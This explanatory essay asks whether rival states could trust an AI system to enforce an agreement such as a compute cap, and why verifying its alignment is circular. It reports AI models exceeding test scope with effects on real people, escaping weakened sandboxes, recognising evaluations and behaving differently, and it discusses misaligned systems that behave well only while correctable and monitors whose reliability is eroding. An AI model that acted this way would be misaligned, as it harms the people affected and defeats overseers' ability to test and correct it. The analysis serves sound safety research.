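# How Rival States Could Come to Trust an AI Enforcer

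## What a machine enforcer is and why the order of steps matters

A machine enforcer is an AI system with authority to detect breaches of an agreement, judge them and act against the violator. None exists yet. The idea appears in a small literature, much of it essays and working papers. Its writers expect advanced AI to intensify the rivalry between great powers, and they doubt that ordinary treaties would hold. They usually have in mind an agreement to limit dangerous AI development, with the United States and China as the most important parties.

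Diplomacy has gone nowhere near this far. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed in November that people must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how this will work. An AI system that could act against a state without human approval would be hard to reconcile with that pledge.

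### Some vocabulary

A current AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Computers set these weights automatically during training by feeding the model enormous amounts of text and other data, measuring how far each output is from the target, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The computing power this requires, which comes mostly from specialised chips, is called compute. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model.

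An AI agent is a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language and works on its own to carry it out, planning and using tools such as web search. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents and the law, takes this definition from the legal researchers Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi. Many enforcement proposals assume a stronger system, a superintelligence, which far outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

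An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals and respects the limits its makers intended. A rival state has no reason to take the makers' word that an enforcer is aligned, so it needs verified alignment, which is alignment backed by evidence that a sceptical outsider can check.

### Enforcing a cap on compute

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement that caps the compute used in any AI training run. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies a wider agreement that includes China and the NATO states. Such a cap slows AI progress but doesn't stop it, because developers can keep improving their data and algorithms. The parties can raise the cap in steps as the danger recedes.

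Suppose a data centre in one of the two countries draws far more electricity than its declared work should need. Dealing with this involves four functions: monitoring, judging, choosing a response and carrying it out.

Monitoring means collecting facts, perhaps from satellite images, power records, chip sales and the data centre's own logs, to produce a finding such as "this many chips ran for this many weeks". Before that, the parties have to turn their broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by people from both countries, addresses this task.

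Judging means deciding whether the facts amount to a breach. If the operator ran two jobs, each at 90 per cent of the cap, and then merged the results into one model, the text of the agreement may not settle whether that was one training run or two. In a 2025 proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman suggests handling such ambiguities much as courts interpret statutes, with a panel of people, of AIs, or of people with AI help. Neyman also suggests that the enforcer could instead simulate an agreed panel and follow the decision that panel would reach.

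Choosing a response is a separate matter, since a small overshoot from sloppy accounting should not be treated like a secret run at ten times the cap. Finke lists sanctions, an appeal to the UN Security Council, and a more unusual option in which the parties jointly hold cryptographic keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any party could then halt another's work by withholding its key.

Then somebody has to carry out the response by imposing the sanctions, withholding the key or, at the extreme, putting the data centre out of action. States guard this function most closely and have been more willing to share the monitoring. In nuclear arms control, a separate agreement set up the International Atomic Energy Agency to carry out inspections, while other treaties contain the limits. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed international agreement on AI, cites this precedent in its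 notes.

An AI system could hold any one of these functions without the others. An AI that monitors power records, for example, only detects and warns. People worry about the handover, the step at which an AI system gains the power to act against violators without human approval. Neyman's proposal includes that step. The system, named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal "night-watchman" state, would keep the peace among nations. It would warn a government that was preparing an invasion and, if the warning failed, destroy that government's weapons without injuring people. It would also block or audit any training run that might produce a comparably powerful rival, in effect enforcing a compute cap. As a safeguard, Neyman considers dividing the watchman into several systems, so that one decides what to do, another checks that the decision is within the watchman's remit, and another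 acts.

### Why a machine

People have long written treaties without machines to enforce them, so the proposal needs a reason. The 2026 post *freeing thucydides* gives the fullest one, and credits the central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. It starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there is almost always a settlement both would prefer to war, even when everyone knows who would win.

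The post draws its explanation from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. States hide or misstate their strength and intentions, so they can't find a settlement that suits them both. Even when they find one, they can't make their promises believable, because a state that disarms gives its neighbours the opportunity to break their word. The same difficulty drives the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war between a rising power and an established one. The rising state can't guarantee how it will act once it is stronger, so the established state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

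On this account, states lack an enforcer that can punish defection and also safely receive and check their secrets. Inside a country, the government does much of this job, and strangers can sign contracts because courts and police enforce them. Some states have created an enforcer over themselves, as the American states did when they federated and the members of the European Union did when they gave up some of their sovereignty. No global body has ever held that kind of power over rival great powers.

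The compute cap shows why protecting secrets matters as much as punishing violations. To prove that a run stayed under the cap, an American company might have to open its code, data and training logs. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, and a Chinese inspector who read those records could take home much of the knowledge behind it. An AI inspector could in principle read everything and report only "within the cap" or "over the cap". Its operators could then erase its memory so that it kept none of the secrets, which is impossible with a human inspector.

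The post adds that an AI in control of weapons could come with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. AI systems have to be capable of holding military power, people have to trust them enough, and the deal has to be better than the alternative. This does not necessarily require superhuman intelligence. If the alternative is a pre-emptive war, or falling hopelessly behind within months, a leader might accept the deal despite considerable remaining doubt.

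The author doubts that trust will be much of an obstacle, because by then leaders will already rely on AI to run their armies and economies, and those same systems will explain why the deal is a good one. But a president who trusts an American system has no reason yet to trust one that China helped build. A persuasive system could also win a leader's confidence without deserving it.

One reader of Neyman's proposal had a different doubt. Human institutions can already make very strong commitments, yet powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when they could find them. If governments avoid judges because they dislike losing, a better judge won't help. That reader did think an impartial executor that would not use its surveillance for other purposes might be a big gain, and this seems the sounder part of the case for a machine. A reader of *freeing thucydides* asked whether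 rising stakes would lead to a deal, or whether some government would find the uncertainty about losing intolerable and go to war first. The post's author concedes that faster change makes promises harder to believe, but hopes it also increases the pressure to negotiate. Neither has evidence on which effect is larger.

### Three things that are easily taken for an enforcer

In the earlier example of the data centre with the suspicious power bill, a verification tool would report to both governments that the run had passed the cap, but do nothing more. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes a treaty-following agent, which obeys its own state except where an order would breach a named treaty. It would refuse to launch the run, but it would do nothing about a run that some other system launched. A machine enforcer would stop the run whoever had ordered it, under the authority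 of the agreement that both states signed. A single world power, meaning one state or institution that nobody can resist, might close the data centre or take it over for its own use, and would need no one's consent.

The line between an enforcer and a world power is thin, because a treaty enforcer that is strong and durable enough has become a world power with a narrow job. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how permanent AI-run institutions could become, concludes that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the power to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. One of the study's sample agendas is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. In *freeing thucydides*, too, negotiation ends with a single holder of military force.

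Neyman tries to keep the two apart by limiting the watchman's duties and letting the major powers amend or retire it if they all agree. The rule is sensible, but whether a system stronger than every army would accept its own retirement depends on its alignment.

### Five premises

The problem of order arises from five premises, which are easier to assess one at a time.

1. An enforcer must be able to defeat a violator. Call the gain from a secret training run G, the chance that the enforcer catches it p, and the cost that the enforcer can then impose C. Cheating doesn't pay if p × C is larger than G, so an enforcer that catches half of all violations must be able to impose a cost more than twice the gain. With AI the gain could be enormous, as Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, stresses. If the secret run gave its owner a decisive advantage,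 a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, nobody could impose C afterwards. The enforcer has to be able to stop the run before it pays off.

2. That strength is safe only with verified alignment. A system that can overpower China or the United States and has the wrong goals, or a concealed loyalty to one party, is a worse danger than the breach it was supposed to prevent. The evidence also has to convince both capitals. Washington's confidence in the enforcer is worth little to Beijing.

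3. No method yet provides verified alignment. *AGI and Lock-in* described the alignment problem as unsolved in 2023. Three years later Finke still treats it as an open problem how to establish that safety research and other preparations have lowered the risk enough to lift a cap. Even the hopeful author of *freeing thucydides* grants that inspecting a model's weights does not by itself tell anyone how it will behave, and that every means of verification needs verifying in its turn.

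4. Building the enforcer shifts power to the builder. A system strong enough to restrain great powers is strong enough to coerce them, and whoever builds it has it before anyone else does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that destabilising AI developments could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. Neyman has the same fear about states that are behind, which might start a nuclear war to keep an enemy from pulling out of reach.

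5. Dangerous capabilities spread in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with AI that can do the work of a skilled hacker or virologist, which would put catastrophic attacks within reach of many more people. States can catch up quickly as well. By the figures that Finke uses, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

Verified alignment should come before the handover, so there is reason to wait as long as nobody knows how to achieve it. But waiting has a downside if dangerous capabilities are spreading. It is also unstable, because a government that expects its rival to build an enforcer first has a motive to race or attack. A cautious state and a frightened one could therefore accept all five premises and still disagree about whether to wait.

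Some premises are firmer than others. How much strength an enforcer needs depends partly on hardware. If each party held a key that the other's data centres needed to run, a violator could be stopped without fighting by withholding the key, though this would work only for chips that the keys cover. Finke pessimistically assumes that no such keys exist and that little besides reputation holds the parties to the agreement. Neyman allows for a weaker watchman that relies on diplomacy.

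Manheim proposes that states publicly declare now that any defector should lose more than it gained. A superintelligence created by a defection would then have clear guidance on how to penalize the defector. The declaration would take little effort and might deter somebody. But a superintelligence loyal to the defector would ignore it, so the scheme relies on the kind of alignment that, according to the third premise, nobody can yet verify.

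Neyman's detailed plan assumes that developers have already basically worked out how to train AI systems they can trust, which is the hardest step. If they haven't, Neyman suggests a more conventional treaty, under which the major powers would build stronger AI gradually, with enough transparency for each side to verify the other's training procedures.

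## Why checking the enforcer's alignment is circular

A government would have to check an enforcer's alignment before giving it power over anyone. There is an argument that it can't do this without assuming the answer:

1. A state can trust an enforcer only if it has evidence of how the system acts when it holds real power.
2. Only a system that holds real power can produce that evidence directly.
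3. The substitutes are tests, inspection of the system's internals, and checks by other AI systems. Each relies on a tool that itself needs checking, or on the system not recognising that it is in a test.
4. Nobody can yet vouch for the tools, and current models often recognise tests.

If all of this holds, a state has to hand over power to find out whether handing it over is safe. Checking also leads to a regress, since every checker must itself be checked. But evidence comes in degrees, so the strength of the argument depends on how far each premise holds.

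### Why power matters to the evidence

Engineers can approve a bridge without testing it under the heaviest load it will ever carry, because a well-tested theory lets them predict its response to large loads from its response to small ones. No comparable theory exists for predicting a neural network's behaviour in one setting from its behaviour in another.

Good behaviour from a weak system also may not show how it would behave with power. Developers can retrain or switch off a weak system that misbehaves, so even one with bad goals has reason to behave well if it has some foresight. It loses that reason once nobody can correct it.

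Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an enforcer is misaligned. It runs a test that every aligned system passes and half of all misaligned systems fail. A pass lowers the estimate to about 5 per cent. Now suppose that misaligned systems can tell they are being tested nine times in ten, and behave well when they can. They then pass 95 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9.5 per cent.

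If a misaligned system acts badly only when it has a real prospect of winning, and no test offers one, passing a hundred tests is hardly better evidence of alignment than passing one. A good record in minor jobs has the same weakness. Repeated tests would be strong evidence if each were an independent chance to catch the system. With a 5 per cent chance of being caught each time, a misaligned system would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing all hundred.

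Tests sometimes have real consequences by accident, as one did in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as was then their standard practice, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

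AISI's researchers then rebuilt the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

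Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This rule is sensible, and it means that failing a test is strong evidence against a candidate enforcer, while passing is only weak evidence in its favour. Mistaking real people for simulated ones would itself be a serious fault in a system that could disable a data centre.

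### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the results aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's researchers examined the model Mythos Preview with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. They found that in about 29 per cent of transcripts the model suspected it was being tested but did not write this down, as Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported in April 2026. Anthropic later described Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated as significant and "not always verbalized". A government that only read a model's written reasoning would therefore miss some cases in which the model suspected a test.

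For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of evaluation awareness connect to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

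The highest figure comes from AISI, which published its findings on 2 December. In one pre-deployment test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of the episodes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A government could hardly assume, then, that the model had mistaken the test for real life. This doesn't make 96 per cent of the results worthless, because the model may have considered the possibility without believing it or acting on it.

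None of this would matter if models behaved the same whether or not they were aware of being evaluated. Anthropic asks for this property, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The post criticises Anthropic's published report on Mythos 5.2 for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

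*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in ordinary use at OpenAI. It looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. On this evidence, a test may make a model look worse than it is, rather than better, because the model has misread what the testers want.

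A smaller experiment points the other way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task designed to tempt a model into taking an illicit shortcut. Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions said that the task measured agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and the post calls it very tentative, but the difference between the two successive versions is still striking.

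A government that knew its tests always made models look better aligned than they are could discount the results, but it can't easily correct for a bias that changes direction from one model to the next.

### What a "low" risk rating rests on

Developers still reach verdicts despite these problems. Anthropic, for example, rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports one result supporting that rating. Testers deliberately weakened a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

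A fall from 39 to 3 per cent could mean that training has improved, or that newer models more often recognise the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's more frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. After the July incident, Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed over which explanation accounted for the better behaviour of newer models. If two expert bodies with close access can't settle this, a rival government with less access is unlikely to.

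Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August about earlier models, gives the kind of reasoning behind such a rating. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. Four lines of evidence support the claim about unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of the training actually used, and the alignment tests. Each alone supports at most "unlikely", but together they support "very unlikely", which is fair if they can't all fail for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could weaken at least two of them at once, and the report acknowledges that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's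 review of the risk assessment, which is useful as a second opinion but can't establish that Claude itself is trustworthy.

Anthropic had moved its rating from "very low" to "low" that summer, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents had effects outside the tests, and they changed the company's assessment when its planned tests had not. This somewhat supports the premise that direct evidence is hard to replace.

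The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the low rating for Mythos 5.2, but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes marginal judgements under Anthropic's safety policy as "a function of vibes". Even if the rating is right, it would not transfer to an enforcer, because it depends largely on the model lacking the means to do great harm unnoticed and on people and software being ready to stop it. An enforcer strong enough to restrain China or the United States would have those means by design, and there might be nobody left who could stop it.

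### Checkers that need checking

Besides testing, developers look inside models and use other AI systems to monitor them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditing by people or systems that try to provoke bad behaviour. It also explains where each method falls short.

Inspection of internals works better than the circularity argument might suggest. Jordan Taylor, who works on this at AISI, personally thinks researchers can usually find hidden goals that someone has deliberately planted in a model, provided the model has some awareness of them. Taylor calls current oversight "pretty decent" but suspects that it is easier now than it will be later. Researchers can also measure how often their tools find goals they planted, but not how often they find goals that arise unintentionally in training. *Loss of Oversight*, by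 Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

Using AI to watch AI is already routine. A monitor is typically one advanced model that reviews the actions and written reasoning of another (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This only works if the monitor is reliable and the watched system's reasoning is informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make monitoring possible through AISI's tests of new models, and found many weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

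In practice the regress ends, perhaps with a simple monitor that people can easily check and that might still catch a much stronger system misbehaving. But the strongest enforcer would need the strongest monitor, and a state that could verify that monitor's alignment could probably have verified the enforcer's in the same way.

### Whether good training carries over

A state would not need to see the enforcer holding power if it knew that good behaviour learned in training carried over to new situations. Engineers use structural theory in roughly this way, to predict whether a bridge will hold before it carries traffic.

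Some training does carry over to situations unlike those in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results on separate audits.

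That last result should worry a rival state more than it worries Anthropic, because Anthropic knows how it trained the model. An outsider who saw only the excellent test score could not tell whether it came from training that generalizes.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, gave a gloomier general picture in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some methods carry over surprisingly far but many don't, and researchers find out which by running further tests. Even the best result so far shows transfer only from one low-stakes setting to another. Nobody has measured transfer to a setting in which the model can defeat an army, as an enforcer could.

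### Is a machine harder to check than an official?

Human institutions face a similar circularity. A president can't observe how a general would behave with an army before giving the general one, but states still appoint generals.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman grant that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans, but they expect this could reverse. Most people always have desires besides the goal they are given, such as survival or status, while developers who understood how to instil goals could build a system that pursued the intended goal more single-mindedly. Developers could also run an AI through large numbers of simulated crises, and they might design it so that supervisors could read its thoughts directly.

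They also suggest remedies for an enforcer whose goals shift as it learns, none of which a constitutional court could use on its judges. The enforcer's operators could regularly reset it to a state they had already tested. For an important decision, they could start a fresh copy with the original values, or take a majority vote among copies with slightly different backgrounds.

An enforcer's single-mindedness is an advantage only if its goal is right. Votes among copies and resets protect well against random drift, but not against a flaw that was there from the start, since every copy would have it. Simulated crises may not reveal the flaw either, because the AI may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Reading the AI's thoughts would depend on tools that we can only hope to have in the future.

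The comparison with the general also ignores the limits on a general's power. A general needs soldiers who obey, grows old and can be outvoted or arrested, so a mistaken appointment rarely gives one person permanent control. An automated enforcer might not need anyone's cooperation. A better comparison is appointing someone to rule without rivals, which constitutions generally try to prevent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that enough time and effort would probably produce an adequate solution to alignment, but they leave open whether anyone will put in that time and effort.

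### Rival models that agree

Carl Shulman has also proposed a way for rival states to avoid relying on each other's word. Each would train its own AI system to track the truth, for example by rewarding it for accurate forecasts and for answers that people can later check. The states would then ask their systems the same questions, including whether the proposed enforcer is safe, and compare the answers. The Chinese government would not need to trust an American model, because it could ask a system built by its own engineers.

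This removes part of the problem. If the American developers had lied about their design, a capable Chinese model that examined the same material might detect the lie. A disagreement would also be useful, because both sides would then know where to look.

The proposal still needs each state to trust its own model's judgment about how the enforcer will behave after the handover, which nobody can check until it is too late. A model could be excellent at forecasting, mathematics and everything else its trainers can check, and still be wrong or dishonest about this. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence if they learned from similar text by similar methods, since they might share the same mistake.

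### A regress that somebody broke

Computer security has faced this kind of problem before, and there someone found a way out.

A compiler translates source code, the readable text in which people write programs, into the machine code that a computer runs. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to sabotage a compiler so that reading source code would not reveal the sabotage. One change made the compiler add a secret way in whenever it translated the program that checks users' passwords. A second change made it insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source code, and every new compiler built with the sabotaged one would still contain them. An inspector's own tools would not help if the same compiler had produced them.

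David Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, appeared in a 2005 paper and then in a 2009 doctoral thesis. It takes two steps, described here for the simplest case, a compiler that translated its own source code. Wheeler first translates that source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler should behave as the source code specifies, though its machine code looks quite different because the two compilers translate differently. Wheeler then uses this new compiler to translate the same source code again.

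If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it also behaves as its source code dictates, so it would have produced the same translation. The second product should therefore match the suspect bit for bit. If it doesn't, and the translation contains nothing that varies between runs, such as a time stamp, the suspect contains something that isn't in its source code. Wheeler applied the method to the widely used GCC compiler and used it to expose a deliberately sabotaged Lisp compiler.

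The unrelated compiler only has to translate this one program correctly and not carry matching sabotage, so it can be slow and badly written. Wheeler therefore ended the regress without a perfectly trusted tool. An attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in the same way, and a sceptic can keep adding more compilers to the check.

Training a neural network is a little like compiling, in that it turns a recipe of code, data and random choices into weights. Matching outputs from two compilers are useful because people can read the source code and see what the program does. But no line in a training recipe states how the finished model will behave when it can overpower a country. If rival inspectors reproduced the weights exactly, they would know that the weights came from the declared recipe, which would help rule out a hidden loyalty added afterwards. They still wouldn't know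 whether the recipe produces an aligned system.

Matching weights are also harder to get. Training runs with different random choices produce different weights even when everyone is honest, and small rounding differences between chips can have the same effect. So a mismatch would not show sabotage. The parties could compare how the two models behave, but that would mean relying on tests again.

Wheeler's method also assumes that an attacker is unlikely to have compromised both compilers, but misalignment can arise without an attacker. If a common training method tends to reward systems for looking good to their graders, labs in California and Hangzhou could independently produce systems with the same flaw, and those systems might well agree with each other. This is the main weakness in Shulman's proposal, and it would be smaller if the two states trained their models in very different ways.

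### Proofs about narrow systems

A mathematical proof offers another way to end the regress, because a small, simple program can check even a very long proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around this fact. The approach needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI system meets the specification within the model. Beijing would not have to trust the person or AI that produced the proof.

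Researchers had already proved some properties of small networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified safety properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 simple switching units. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small language-model-style networks that pick the largest number from a short list. They found that understanding a network's workings better gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds, but that small unexplained errors add up, which makes the method hard to extend to larger networks. Since then, AI systems have become very good at writing machine-checkable proofs, so writing the proofs is less of an obstacle.

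The harder part is writing down what to prove. "Never withhold a key unless both governments have signed the order" is a precise statement about a small program, and proving it would be useful. "Punish only genuine breaches of the compute cap" depends on things outside the program, such as whether the power records are accurate and what counts as one training run. A proof would cover a mathematical model of those things, and a state that wanted to cheat would look for places where the model differs from the world.

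Formal guarantees therefore suit the locks, keys and reporting channels around an enforcer much better than they suit its judgement. If a simple, proven mechanism limits what the system can physically do, less depends on its alignment, but the limits also reduce its ability to defeat a violator.

### How much evidence would be enough

No one verifies a treaty partner perfectly either, and a leader might accept an enforcer that was better than the alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader expects a 10 per cent chance of a great-power war over the next decade without an enforcer, and assumes that an aligned one would prevent it. Suppose also that the leader regards a misaligned enforcer as five times as bad as the war, because there might be no recovery. For the handover to be worth it, the leader would need enough evidence to put the chance of misalignment below 2 per cent.

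To lower an initial estimate of the chance of misalignment from 10 per cent to 2, the leader would need checks that a misaligned system fails more than four times in five. The evidence on evaluation awareness gives little reason to think that today's tests would catch a misaligned system that often if it had something to gain by passing. Both governments would need to reach that level of confidence, starting from different estimates and with different access to the evidence.

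The acceptable chance of misalignment also depends on how likely war seems. If the expected chance of war rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the acceptable chance of misalignment rises from 2 to 10 per cent, and the leader in this example would accept the enforcer without any checks. A frightened government could therefore decide that the evidence was enough even though nobody had learned anything new about the enforcer.

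## The advantage of whoever builds the enforcer first

Even if researchers solved alignment and both Washington and Beijing accepted the evidence, someone would still have to build the enforcer, and it would obey its builder until the handover.

Whoever builds the enforcer first could gain a decisive advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". An enforcer that can hold the United States and China to a compute cap must come close to that. It has to find a data centre that a government is hiding, get past the government's defences, shut the site down and survive the government's response, which could include nuclear weapons. Those abilities would work just as well against a ministry or an air-defence network. Only the enforcer's instructions, which the builder writes, confine it to data centres.

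An enforcer with limited powers would be less dangerous in one country's hands. If it could only withhold keys from registered chips, its owner would have power over other countries' AI industries but not over their armies.

### A promise to submit later

A well-meaning government might announce that it will build the enforcer alone, because that is fastest, and place it under a treaty once it works. Its rival must decide whether to wait or act first, for example by sabotaging the project. Suppose that acting first is worth 30 to the rival, after allowing for the damage from the conflict that follows. If the rival waits, the outcome is worth 50 to it if the builder keeps its promise and 0 if the builder breaks it. If the rival believes the builder will keep its promise with probability p, waiting is worth 50p, which matches or exceeds the value of acting first only if p is at least 60 per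 cent.

A rival that sees a 50 per cent chance of the builder keeping its promise therefore attacks, even if the builder was sincere and both would have been better off under the treaty. Sincerity is of limited help because the builder must keep its promise at a time when nobody can force it to. By then the builder may have new leaders, and they will have respectable reasons to delay, for example that the treaty needs more work or that the rival has cheated on something else.

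A similar dispute arose over the atomic bomb. In 1946, when only the United States had one, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, the talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. The United States had a monopoly for four years and did not use it to rule the world, which is some comfort. But it had few bombs for most of that time, so it never had a decisive advantage to give up.

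The builder can try to change the rival's payoffs. If the rival kept enough forces of its own that a broken promise was worth 20 to it instead of 0, it would wait whenever p was above one third. But a rival that strong might also be able to defy the enforcer. The builder could instead protect its project, which would make acting first less attractive to the rival. However, a government that is burying its data centres looks as if it plans to break its word, so p may fall too. Building the enforcer jointly would remove the need for the promise, if the two sides could manage it.

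### What a race does to caution

Each government may conclude that the safest option is to build the enforcer itself. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to finish first.

In one model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability equal to its s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

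Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it also makes disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(e × n). If μ is larger than e × n, every team takes full precautions.

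Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the whole distance between the weakest and strongest possible teams. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
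|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes every case safer, and in this table more teams make every case more dangerous. When capability matters more than it does here, though, extra teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own strength. Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows its own position or anyone else's, which complicates plans that rely on openness between rivals.

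In the last column, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is far ahead can be careful. This is the best argument for a single cautious state to pull ahead and build the enforcer without rushing. But the teams in the model can't attack each other, and a real rival that can't catch up by cutting corners might attack the leader.

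*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. In this model, hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain. This complicates the finding on information but does not contradict it. A racer that knows its rival's strength knows how much safety it must give up to win, but two parties trying to go slowly each need to see whether the other has sped up.

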